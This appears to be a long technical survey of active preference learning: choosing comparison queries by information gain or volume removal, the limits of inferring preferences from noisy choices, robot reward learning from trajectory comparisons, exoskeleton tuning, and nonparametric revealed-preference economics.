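The equiprobable, max-variance rule favors a bisector that makes both answers equally likely and is perpendicular to the posterior's longest direction. The even split keeps the questioner from predicting the answer. Cutting across the longest direction puts most of the probability far from the bisector, where the person chooses reliably. For a fixed list of foods, the rule scores each pair by its steepness-weighted spread minus a penalty for an uneven split.

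The mean-cut, max-variance rule replaces the even split with a cut through the posterior mean. Grünbaum's bound for cuts through the centroid applies to any posterior this model can produce, so each side holds at least 37% of the probability. As the spread grows relative to the noise, the guaranteed information gain approaches 0.95 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The questioner needs to calculate only the posterior's mean and covariance, once per round. With 1,000 sampled points, 50,000 candidate pairs and four dimensions, the rule takes roughly 250 times fewer operations than calculating the information gain for every pair.

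For the equiprobable rule, Canal and colleagues prove an upper bound. Let ε be the geometric mean of the posterior variances, and let k now be the smallest steepness of any query asked. If the questioner can create any pair, the average number of queries needed to bring this mean below ε is at most on the order of

d·log(1/ε) + d²·log(1/ε)/(ε·k²).

The first term is the error-free rate, and no method can beat it by more than a constant factor. The second term accounts for noise. It vanishes as k grows, but for any fixed k it dominates as ε shrinks, because it is proportional to 1/ε. Part of this term is unavoidable. By the calculation above, if no query has a steepness above k, any method needs about 4d/(ε·k²) answers when ε is small. With d = 4, k = 10 and ε = 0.0001, that is 1,600 answers, compared with an error-free minimum of 19. The upper bound has an additional factor of d·log(1/ε),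 which may come from the proof rather than the rule.

Even this guarantee doesn't cover the error in the ideal point, because the geometric mean of the variances measures the posterior's volume, which can be small even when the error is large, as in the earlier strip example. With variances of 0.08, 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.000001 in four directions, the typical error is 0.28, compared with 0.008 for a round posterior of the same volume. Canal and colleagues would have to limit the ratio between the longest and shortest directions to rule this out, and they leave that to later work. Both of their rules cut across the longest direction, so they tend to prevent thin posteriors, but nobody has used this tendency to prove a bound.

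### Eighty simulated answers

Canal and colleagues tested the rules on simulated eaters with random ideal points, asking each 80 queries about the real map of foods. They ran 50 trials per method in four dimensions. Both rules estimated the ideal point about as well as full information gain did, and clearly better than choosing pairs at random.

They also beat two earlier adaptive methods. One was Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm with majority votes, which Canal and colleagues extended to estimate the ideal point. The other was the staged method in Massimino and Davenport's *As you like it* (2018), which draws pairs from a distribution that narrows around the current estimate. Random pairs did better than both when the estimate was the posterior mean. Neither earlier method allows for errors when it picks a query, and in this test, accounting for errors in the estimate helped more than the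 way these methods chose pairs.

Canal and colleagues' rules also ranked foods more accurately than Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm, even though that algorithm was built for ranking. To test this, Canal and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 foods, ranked them by distance from the estimated ideal point, and compared that ranking with the true one.

In a second test, the simulated eaters made normally distributed errors with the same steepness for every pair, while the posterior was calculated as if the errors were logistic, with a steepness that depended on the distance between the foods. All the methods became less accurate, but their ranking stayed the same. Canal and colleagues also report that the advantage persisted despite mismatched errors in seven dimensions, with 40 queries.

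This mismatch is mild. After rescaling, the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than 0.01, so the main discrepancy was in how reliability varied from pair to pair. The simulated eaters still made independent errors, had no bias towards either side of the bisector, and chose more reliably the further they were from it. The food map came from people's judgements of similarity, and each simulated eater was given an ideal point on it, so the experiments don't test whether a real person's liking for foods falls steadily with distance from a favourite point.

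### Random pairs against a shrinking cloud

Massimino and Davenport study the gap between passive and active learning. They assume that the person's ideal point lies in a ball of radius R in d dimensions, and they draw both items in each pair from a normal distribution centred on the ball. If the answers contain no errors, finding every possible ideal point to within a distance ε takes on the order of d·R/ε random comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

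The factor R/ε appears because a random bisector separates two points ε apart with a probability of about ε/R, so it takes about R/ε comparisons on average to get one that separates them. Massimino and Davenport prove that no list of comparisons fixed in advance can avoid this factor. Any such list needs at least (2/e)·d·R/ε comparisons to guarantee the same precision everywhere in the ball. For d = 4 and R/ε = 100, that is 295 comparisons.

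The spread of the items also affects the error. If they lie too close to the centre, almost every bisector passes near it, and the answers give little information about how far the ideal point is from the centre. If they are too spread out, many bisectors miss the ball. The theory uses a variance of 2R²/d per coordinate. In simulations with 50 pairs in two dimensions, the error was smallest near that value.

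The adaptive version works in stages. After each batch of answers, the questioner moves the centre of the distribution to the current estimate and halves its spread. Each stage is the same task scaled down to a smaller ball, so it needs about the same number of comparisons. The total grows with log₂(R/ε) instead of R/ε.

The constants in the proofs are so large that, in four dimensions with R/ε = 100, the proofs guarantee 95% confidence only after about 6.3 million random comparisons or 500,000 adaptive ones. The growth rates are more useful than these totals. Making the target a hundred times finer raises the number of random comparisons to about 980 million, but only doubles the number of adaptive ones to about a million.

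In three-dimensional simulations, Massimino and Davenport divided a fixed number of comparisons among up to ten stages. Using more stages greatly reduced the error when comparisons were plentiful but increased it when they were scarce, because a poor early estimate caused later pairs to be chosen from the wrong part of the map. This may help explain why the staged method did worse than random pairs in the test with 80 noisy answers.

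Massimino and Davenport write that the adaptive result extends easily to noisy answers. The method may extend, but the exponential rate can't hold under their main noise model, because normally distributed errors make choices near the bisector almost random. As with logistic errors, each later stage would need about four times as many answers as the one before.

Massimino and Davenport also consider errors with no assumed pattern, where an adversary may reverse any fraction f of the answers. They bound the error in the ideal point by a term that shrinks as answers accumulate plus a term proportional to f that doesn't. The second term is about 950·f·R, where R is the radius of the region assumed to contain the ideal point, so the bound is useless once the adversary can reverse one answer in a thousand. The method did far better in simulations than the bound guarantees. With 1,000 pairs in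 five dimensions, the error grew rapidly only after the adversary had reversed more than about 17% of the answers. Unlike independent errors, though, reversals by an adversary can leave the estimate permanently off, because the adversary can reverse the answers that separate the true ideal point from a nearby one and so make the person look like someone with slightly different tastes.

### When the error model is wrong

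A questioner who assumes the wrong error model may be overconfident. Suppose the person makes logistic errors with k = 10, but the questioner assumes constant 10% errors and always asks at the posterior median. After 15 answers, the posterior has lost about eight bits of entropy, which corresponds to an interval about 1/250 wide, but the actual error in w is more likely to be around 0.05.

A narrow posterior is not evidence that the model fits. Each query at the median lowers the entropy calculated under the assumed model by 0.53 bits on average, even if the person answers by tossing a coin. Repeating a few queries would expose this mistake, because the person's answers to each would split about evenly, while the model predicts that nine out of ten would match. This check works only if the answers to repeated questions are independent.

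Other mistakes leave no trace in the answers. Imagine that good photographs make a flat more tempting without making it better to live in. If the photographs add b(A) to the appeal of flat A, the person chooses it over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) + b(A) − u(B) − b(B))/σ)).

Utility u and bias b affect the choices only through their sum, u + b. With enough answers, the questioner can find that sum precisely, but not how much of it is utility and how much is bias. For example, someone who loves well-photographed flats and someone who is misled by the photographs answer every query in the same way.

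Answers that may contain errors cannot by themselves show which of two options a person prefers. A person with utility u who errs with probability p gives the same answers, with the same frequencies, as a person with utility −u who errs with probability 1 − p. The constant-error model rules out the second person by assuming that the error probability is below one half, which seems reasonable but which no set of answers could establish.

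Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this point. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation, any reward function could be paired with some planner to produce exactly that behaviour. The proof needs only a planner that outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward function.

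Scientists usually deal with such an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they argue that this preference picks out the wrong explanations here. Three absurd ones are very short once the behaviour is known:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
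- The person wants only to perform each of these actions, and does so perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid each of these actions, and fails perfectly.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour, made up of a planner and a reward function, has to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does. Absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program, so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also barely changes its length, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

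Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and why it counts as a bias. They present this claim as a conjecture with qualitative support.

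Critics of the conjecture argue that the complexity of human wants and biases doesn't show that a shorter program could generate the same behaviour. If people act by pursuing goals with imperfect planning, a description of the goals and the planning might be the shortest program. Critics add that the same argument would also apply to physics, where a preference for simplicity works well even though laws that simply list every event could also "explain" the history of the universe.

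Armstrong's restatement, *Preferences and biases the information argument*, answers that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from assumptions. The conjecture remains open, however, because the shortest program that produces an output can still contain information the output doesn't reveal, such as which of the program's parts represents a goal.

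The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. A planner that seeks the highest reward and one that seeks the lowest differ by a single instruction, so a rule based on length gives little reason to favour either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories of gravity make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one is used. But it does matter which account of a person's wants is used, because two opposite accounts may predict the same choices yet require opposite actions from anyone trying to help that person.

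People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as acting sensibly. An error model is one such assumption. Requiring the error probability p to be below one half rules out the reversed person, and requiring errors to be unrelated to an item's features rules out the misleading photographs.

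Asking people which of their choices were mistakes provides more data, but their answers need their own error model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

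## Teaching a robot a reward function by comparing trajectories

A household robot can reach for a plate quickly or slowly, and pass close to a vase or keep clear of it. Roboticists describe what the owner wants with a reward function, a utility function over the robot's movements. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learn this function by showing a person possible movements and asking which is better. Comparisons help because many people can't steer a many-jointed arm well enough to demonstrate what they want, and Sadigh and colleagues note that people also struggle to rate a movement with a number. Demonstrations can also mislead. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

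Each option in a query is a trajectory, the full sequence of the robot's states and actions. A program summarizes it as a feature vector Φ. In one driving simulation, four features measure how well the car keeps to a lane, how far its speed is from a target, how well it lines up with the road and how close it comes to another car. The reward of a trajectory A is a weighted sum of its features, R(A) = w·Φ(A). The person is assumed to choose between two trajectories with a probability that is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards, so they usually pick the better one but sometimes make mistakes.

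The posterior over w has no simple formula, so the program represents it with a sample of perhaps 100 weight vectors. It draws them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. It then estimates averages over the posterior by averaging over the sample.

### Volume removal

After a person answers a query, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that someone with those weights would give that answer. Before rescaling, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If people never made errors, the volume removed would be the share of the consistent set that the answer rules out.

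Sadigh and colleagues choose the query with the largest expected shortfall, which is

1 − Σ P(q)²,

where P(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over the posterior. With two trajectories this equals 2·P(A)·P(B), so it is largest when both answers are equally likely. For error-free answers, the rule amounts to halving the consistent set.

Sadigh and colleagues give a bound on the number of queries their method needs to converge. In a driving simulation, the method found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose queries actively or didn't design new trajectories for them. They also tested it with real people.

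The rule has a flaw, however, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identified in *Asking Easy Questions*. The best possible query, by this measure, consists of identical trajectories. The proof is short:

1. The probabilities of the K possible answers sum to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K. It equals 1/K only when all the answers are equally likely.
2. No query can therefore score above 1 − 1/K.
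3. If all K trajectories are identical, the person picks each with probability 1/K whatever the weights are, so the query reaches the maximum.

The published proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over the weights. This doesn't match the formula used in the program, but the conclusion holds with either formula.

The odds of an answer can be 50/50 because half the posterior probability is on reward functions that rank each trajectory higher, or because the person can't tell the trajectories apart. Volume removal gives both kinds of question the same score. After ten questions about identical trajectories, the method would have "removed" 99.9% of the volume, but the rescaled posterior would be exactly the same as at the start.

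Volume removal worked in earlier experiments because the search for the best query usually stops at a local optimum, which may be informative. But it could still produce pairs of nearly identical trajectories. If the owner's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, splitting that range evenly might mean asking whether the robot should reach at 4.9 or 5.1.

### Easy and hard questions

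Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing queries by information gain instead, as Canal and colleagues did for foods. Information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the posterior average of the person's own uncertainty.

Suppose a robot's movements have two features, clearance from obstacles and speed, and four weight vectors are equally likely: (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The table compares four queries by the difference between the feature vectors of each query's two trajectories.

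| Query | Difference, A − B | Chance of choosing A under each weight vector | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (0, 0) | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hard | (0.5, −0.5) | 62%, 52%, 48%, 38% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Easy | (5, −5) | 99%, 73%, 27%, 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
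| Easy but uneven | (10, −5) | 100%, 99%, 88%, 1% | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The hard and easy queries split the possible reward functions in the same way, but the easy one gives about 24 times as much information. Volume removal scores them equally, and it ranks the last query below a pair of identical trajectories. Information gain ranks the last query first because the person's greater certainty outweighs the uneven split.

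Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulations: an abstract dynamical system, a car, a machine that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. They simulated people with 100 random weight vectors and let each rule choose from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. Information gain found the direction of the true weights faster in every simulation, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on.

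They then tested the rules on 15 people with the simulated car and tossing machine, and on 12 people with a real Fetch robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and volume removal gave them several pairs they couldn't tell apart. Afterwards, participants in the car and tossing tasks saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and significantly preferred the one based on information gain. The participants had ranked the features in advance to make their choices more consistent, so people without that preparation might give noisier answers.

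In their 2020 study, Bıyık and colleagues start from demonstrations. If people are likelier to demonstrate trajectories with higher rewards, the posterior before the first query is proportional to

prior(w) · e^(β·w·S),

where S is the sum of the demonstrations' feature vectors and β measures how reliable the demonstrations are. They prove that demonstrations should come before queries. The robot can't choose what a demonstration will cover, but it can aim its questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear. In simulations and two user studies with a Fetch arm, the combination learned rewards more efficiently than either source alone.

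### Letting people say "about equal"

A person who can't see a difference may prefer to say so. Bıyık and colleagues add that option with a parameter δ, the smallest difference a person notices. The person chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (R(A) − R(B)))),

and likewise for B. The remaining probability, which equals (e^(2δ) − 1)·P(A)·P(B), goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, people give this answer 46% of the time for identical trajectories and 10% of the time when the rewards differ by 3.

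The option partly fixes volume removal, because a query comparing identical trajectories now scores 0.64, below the maximum of 0.67 for a query with three equally likely answers. Learning was still faster with information gain, with or without the option.

An answer of "about equal" is also informative, because it suggests that the weights lie near the hyperplane on which the two trajectories tie, while an ordinary choice only makes one side of that hyperplane more probable. In three of the four simulations, using the "about equal" answers worked better than discarding them. The option also helped when the program had to estimate δ along with the weights.

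### When a question isn't worth asking

Questions take time, and a tired person may answer badly. Bıyık and colleagues therefore give each query a penalty, in the same units as information gain, and choose the query with the highest gain minus penalty. The robot stops asking when every query's penalty exceeds its gain.

The proof uses submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. On average, several answers together give no more information than the sum of what each would give if it came first. So if no single query is worth its cost now, no list of queries is worth its total cost.

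To test the rule, they assigned a lower cost to pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret than pairs that differ in several. They set the overall cost level using 100 simulated people and tested it on another 100. The rule ended the questioning close to the point where total information minus total cost peaked.

### What greedy selection guarantees

All these methods are greedy: they pick the best next query without planning the ones after it, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. Submodularity limits how much information this loses. Bıyık and colleagues show that greedy selection from a finite list gathers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it uses ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Guaranteeing 95% takes three times as many, so if the best 20 questions would yield 10 bits, 60 greedy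 ones would yield at least 9.5.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) attributes a similar guarantee to volume removal, also based on submodularity. But the guarantee covers only the volume removed, so a robot that kept asking someone to compare identical trajectories would satisfy it perfectly.

Diminishing returns also matter when a program sends several questions at once. *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, explains that choosing the highest-scoring queries produces a batch of near-copies. Each query looks valuable alone, but most of their information overlaps.

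The guarantee for information gain and the proof of the stopping rule both assume that the questions are fixed in advance. In practice, the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answers. A guarantee for that case requires adaptive submodularity, which means that a question's expected gain never rises as the person answers other questions, whatever the answers are.

Volume removal has this property when answers are error-free. Let a and b be the volumes on the two sides of a cut. If all remaining weights are equally likely, the answer removes b with probability a/(a + b) and a with probability b/(a + b), so the expected removal is

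2ab/(a + b).

This quantity falls whenever a or b falls, and earlier answers can only make a and b smaller. Greedy selection therefore needs at most a logarithmic factor more queries than the best adaptive plan.

Information gain can lose the property when answers are noisy. Imagine a robot that hands someone a cup. The features are height, side and speed, and four weight vectors are equally likely: (1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, −1). The person therefore cares about either height or side, and those who care about height also like speed. Three queries are available, each with trajectories that differ in one feature:

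- The height query has a difference of 10. People who care about height answer it reliably and the others toss a coin, so it gives 0.50 bits.
- The side query works the same way for people who care about side, and also gives 0.50 bits.
- The speed query has a difference of 2.2. Everyone answers it correctly 90% of the time, so it gives 0.53 bits.

If the person prefers the faster movement, the chance that they care about height becomes 90%, and the height query gives 0.90 bits instead of 0.50, because this preference makes it likely that the person can answer the query.

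This means the stopping rule can fail. If questions are worth asking only when they yield more than 0.6 bits each on average, the robot asks nothing under the rule, since the best single query yields only 0.53. But asking about speed and then about whichever feature the answer indicates would yield 1.43 bits, more than the 1.2 needed to justify two questions. The rule is optimal for lists of questions fixed in advance, but a robot that adapts its questions can stop too soon.

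Greedy selection can also yield less information overall. If the speed difference is only 1.73, people answer correctly 85% of the time and the query gives 0.39 bits. A greedy robot with two questions would ask about height and side, for a total of 1.00 bits, but it would get 1.24 bits if it started with speed.

The loss can be much larger in other problems. Daniel Golovin, Andreas Krause and Debajyoti Ray showed in 2010 that greedily halving the candidates, which is nearly optimal without noise, can perform very poorly with noise. In 2015, Yuxin Chen and colleagues proved that greedy information gain is nearly optimal if the noise leaves different outcomes distinguishable enough, and gave examples in which it fails otherwise. This condition is harder to meet when a query compares trajectories that are nearly tied.

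### Giving the robot better questions to choose from

A selection rule can only choose among the available trajectories. If a robot learns on a map with no grass, none of its queries can reveal how much the owner minds grass, so the reward functions consistent with the owner's answers still include a wide range of values for grass.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) let the program redesign the map. It draws contrasting weight vectors from the posterior, finds the best route for each and picks the pair of routes with the highest information gain. It repeats this on a series of imagined maps, using earlier results to decide which map to try next, and shows the person the most informative pair it finds.

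In tests on ten simulated people with different weights, the method converged within 15 queries, while the next best method took about 25 when it converged at all. The robot then planned routes on new maps with four types of terrain. The reward for its routes averaged 0.7% below the best possible, compared with 4.4% below when the queries came from random movements on one map. The shortfall was 4.5% with contrasting weight vectors but no new maps, and 4.8% with new maps but a different way of generating routes, so the improvement came from combining contrasting weight vectors with new maps. On street maps, the shortfall fell from 0.33% to 0.01%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

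Another way to improve the questions is to work out what earlier teaching missed. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer it around a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot then wrongly infers that distance from people doesn't matter, and it uses its first queries to correct that mistake.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the prior before the first query. Their program estimates from the demonstrations which features the person neglected, and asks a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the other features, treats the weights of the neglected features as completely unknown, and pushes the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. The information-gain rule for choosing questions stays the same, but it now favours questions about the neglected features.

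In simulations, the corrected prior improved the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in a task with two neglected features.

Merker and colleagues also tried telling people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, both the corrected prior and these explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. However, the program had the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test how well it could identify them.

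In the longer simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but then the learned reward got worse as the robot put too much weight on that feature. A person who attends only to distance from people reveals how they feel about that distance, but not how much laptop safety they would give up for it. Some participants noticed the problem, including one who wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

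### Many dimensions and neural networks

Choosing queries by information gain works less well as the number of unknown weights grows. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 people who each ranked four trajectories in each of 30 rounds. They measured alignment, which is 1 when the estimated weights point in the true direction and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Averaged over the rounds, information gain scored 0.928 with four weights and 0.374 with 32. A method that searches for better trajectories and keeps the options in each query well apart scored 0.882 with four weights and 0.517 with 32.

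Part of the drop may come from how Dennler and colleagues calculated information gain. They computed the robot's uncertainty from its single most probable weight vector, whereas the full formula averages over the posterior. Information gain also did better than the alternative in some of their tests, giving the most accurate weights in each of four robot tasks with four-dimensional features.

They also point out that choosing queries by information gain can discourage the person answering them. This rule favours pairs of trajectories that are far apart but that the current estimate rates as equal. If the possible feature vectors fill a ball, the two points that fit this best lie on opposite sides of its equator, where the reward is halfway between the best and the worst. The robot may therefore show the person mediocre movements even when it knows almost exactly what they want. A questioner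 who cares about the quality of the final choice may prefer a rule based on regret.

Neural networks have many more unknowns, and sampling from a posterior over thousands of parameters is slow. Many researchers instead train several networks and ask about pairs of trajectories on which the networks disagree. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep one network and let its parameters vary only within a 200-dimensional subspace. They find the subspace by training the network briefly on a small set of answers and recording the directions in which its parameters move. The posterior is a normal distribution over the 200 coordinates, which the program updates after each answer without revisiting earlier answers.

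Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, this method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives and ran about five times faster than training several networks. Information gain was the only query selection rule that matched or beat random selection with all five methods.

Each answer gives at most one bit, so 60 answers spread evenly over 200 unknowns can narrow the range of each by at most a factor of 2^(60/200), or about 1.23. The method can still predict well because many parameter settings imply nearly the same preferences, and because the choice of subspace has already ruled out most networks. The main tests used simulated answers from a single reward function. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of real people, whose preferences differed, none of the methods predicted the answers well.

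### Hundreds of queries for an exoskeleton

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) consider a robotic exoskeleton that has to learn both how its settings affect outcomes, such as the wearer's energy use, and which outcomes the wearer prefers. It has to learn these at the same time. For each query, the wearer tries a new setting for about two minutes and compares it with the previous one.

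In a simulation of 30 wearers with eight outcomes, random settings took 958 queries to predict 90% of preferences correctly, information gain took 563, and the third rule, boundary lookahead, took 413. Boundary lookahead picks 32 settings whose comparison with the current one is still uncertain, then runs the trial that should most reduce the average uncertainty about all of them, taking into account the information the trial would give about both outcomes and preferences.

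Boundary lookahead needs 545 fewer queries than random settings, which saves about 18 hours of wearing the device. The 413 queries it does need would take nearly 14 hours. Most of that time goes into near-ties, because the test gave equal weight to easy and difficult pairs. For pairs whose rewards differ by at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 queries.

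Choosing queries by information gain did worse than choosing them at random at the highest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins suggest that the method tended to choose queries in regions with little data, where the candidate reward functions disagree only because they extrapolate differently. Answering such a query settles a disagreement that may have little bearing on other choices.

### When the true reward is outside the assumed class

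Park and Collins also ran boundary lookahead with a linear reward model. The model's error levelled off above 10%, so more queries would not have brought it down to the target. The simulated wearers had nonlinear preferences, which no choice of weights could reproduce.

A linear reward can fail even with a single feature. Let x be the level of assistance, from 0 to 1, and suppose the wearer likes 0.6 best and prefers levels closer to it. A linear reward can express only "more is better" or "less is better". The wearer prefers 0.5 to 0.2, which rules out "less is better", and 0.7 to 1, which rules out "more is better". If answers were error-free, no linear reward would fit after these two queries, and the questioner would know that something was wrong.

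A posterior that allows for mistaken answers never rules out every reward function. As answers accumulate, it concentrates on the function in the class that best fits them. The wearer prefers the higher of two levels whenever they add up to less than 1.2, which is true of 68% of random pairs. "More is better" is therefore the best linear description, but it gets the other 32% wrong even with unlimited data.

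Active learning can hide the mistake. If the weight must be +1 or −1, larger differences are always easier to judge under the linear model, so the query with the highest information gain is always no assistance against full assistance. Full assistance is closer to 0.6 than no assistance is, so the wearer chooses it nearly every time. These answers fit "more is better" almost perfectly, so the posterior puts nearly all its probability on +1 and the robot sets the device to its maximum. A few random queries would expose the mistake, because the wearer's answers would contradict the model on about a third of them.

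Adding x² as a second feature solves this case, because the reward 1.2x − x² is linear in the two features and peaks at 0.6. In general, though, the questioner doesn't know which features to add. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues note that some methods for learning from demonstrations assume a rigid form, such as a linear reward, while more flexible ones need enormous amounts of data. A compromise is to use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions that typically assumes only that similar inputs have similar rewards.

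Park and Collins used a Gaussian process as their main reward model, and its error kept falling after the linear model's error levelled off. They also tested it on simulated wearers whose preferences came from other families of functions, including polynomials and small neural networks. After 1,000 queries, its error was between 6.4% and 7.7% for every family.

A flexible function can't make up for a missing feature. If the wearer cares about knee strain and the program never measures it, two settings with identical measurements can still differ in reward. In Park and Collins's simulations, leaving out relevant outcomes sharply increased the error, while adding irrelevant ones increased it only modestly. They recommend including any outcome that might plausibly matter, but not every measurement, since with each extra one the program has to estimate more from the same number of answers.

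## Recovering a preference with no assumed formula

Most of the methods so far assume some form for utility, and if that form is wrong, errors can remain no matter how many answers are collected. The alternative is to start with a set of consistent preferences, each ranking every possible item, and exclude only those that contradict an answer. Economists have worked out when answers still narrow this much larger set toward the true preference, first for purchases and later for pairwise choices.

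### What purchases reveal

A purchase reveals more than a pairwise choice, because the buyer turns down everything else the budget would have covered. Suppose someone divides a holiday budget between beach days and ski days, and an observer records three holidays at different prices (in hundreds of dollars):

| Holiday | Price of a beach day | Price of a ski day | Budget | Days bought (beach, ski) |
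|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | (1, 8) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | (8, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | (2, 3) |

In 1967, Sydney Afriat worked out when some utility function fits a list like this. Buying one bundle when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first, and a chain of such purchases reveals a preference for its first bundle over its last. A list passes Afriat's test, as the three holidays do, if a buyer who reveals a preference for A over B never buys B when A is cheaper.

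Afriat's theorem shows that if a person's purchases pass the consistency test, some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits them. Because this function is increasing, it can't be the trivial one that values all bundles equally. Concavity implies that the person's preferences are convex, meaning that a mix of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two.

*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) shows how to recover preferences from such purchases without assuming a formula for utility. The method bounds the indifference curve through any bundle, including one the buyer has never bought, such as (3, 3). It would have cost 9 on each of the first two holidays, so the buyer prefers both (1, 8) and (8, 1) to it. It also has more beach days than (2, 3) and as many ski days, so the buyer prefers it to everything the third budget could have bought.

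If preferences are convex, a holiday with two beach days needs at most 5.5 ski days to be exactly as good as (3, 3). This is because mixing (1, 8) and (3, 3) equally gives (2, 5.5), and under convexity this mix is at least as good as (3, 3).

The lower bound is 3.4 ski days for a holiday with two beach days to be as good as (3, 3). Suppose that 3.3 ski days were enough. The buyer prefers (8, 1) to (3, 3), so every mix of (2, 3.3) and (8, 1) would be at least as good as (3, 3). But the mix with three beach days has only 2.9 ski days, which is worse than (3, 3).

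| Beach days | Ski days needed to match (3, 3), convex preferences | Ski days needed if more is better but preferences may not be convex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| 2 | 3.4 to 5.5 | 3 to 8 |
| 4 | 1 to 2.6 | 1 to 3 |

Varian's bounds hold only for convex preferences, although he presented them as valid for any utility function that fits the purchases. *Non-Parametric Bounds for Non-Convex Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2016) shows this and proposes the looser bounds in the last column. For example, a skier might get little from days four to seven but a lot from day eight, which completes a course. This skier could buy all three holidays in the table and still prefer (3, 3) to (2, 6), although Varian's bounds imply the opposite.

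In one of Halevy and colleagues' examples, an investor likes lopsided portfolios. After two purchases, Varian's bounds rank a portfolio that pays 1.39 for certain above one that pays either 0.39 or 1.81 with equal probability. The investor actually prefers the second portfolio, which has a utility of 1.50, compared with 1.47 for the first.

More purchases would not expose the mistake. By Afriat's theorem, any purchases that fit some utility function also fit a concave one, so they can't show that preferences aren't convex. The skier would not buy (2, 6) at any prices. A direct choice between (2, 6) and (3, 3) can expose the mistake, which is why Halevy and colleagues recommend pairwise comparisons.

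Purchases can still determine a preference in the limit under stronger assumptions. Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1978 that if the observed budgets become varied enough, every sequence of preferences that fits the purchases converges to the preference that generated them. His theorem requires that purchases not change too abruptly with income and that they meet a condition at extreme prices. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, note that without such conditions two different preferences can lead to the same purchases. Lloyd Shapley gave an example of two such preferences, which could be distinguished by observing pairwise choices.

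### When pairwise choices determine a preference

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove a convergence theorem for pairwise choices among almost any kind of item. A person picks one item from each pair, and a preference fits the answer if it ranks the chosen item at least as high as the other. Being indifferent between all items fits every possible set of answers, so the questioner has to exclude some preferences in advance. The theorem needs three main conditions:

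- Every preference in the assumed class is locally strict. If A is at least as good as B, then some tiny change to the two items makes A strictly better. This rules out thick zones of indifference, where small changes never matter.
- The class is closed. If preferences in the class converge to a limit, the limit also belongs to the class.
- The queries are exhaustive. The items in them eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible item, and the questioner eventually asks about every pair of items used.

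Roughly, a sequence of preferences converges to a limit if every strict preference in the limit also holds in the sequence from some point on, even when the two items being compared change slightly.

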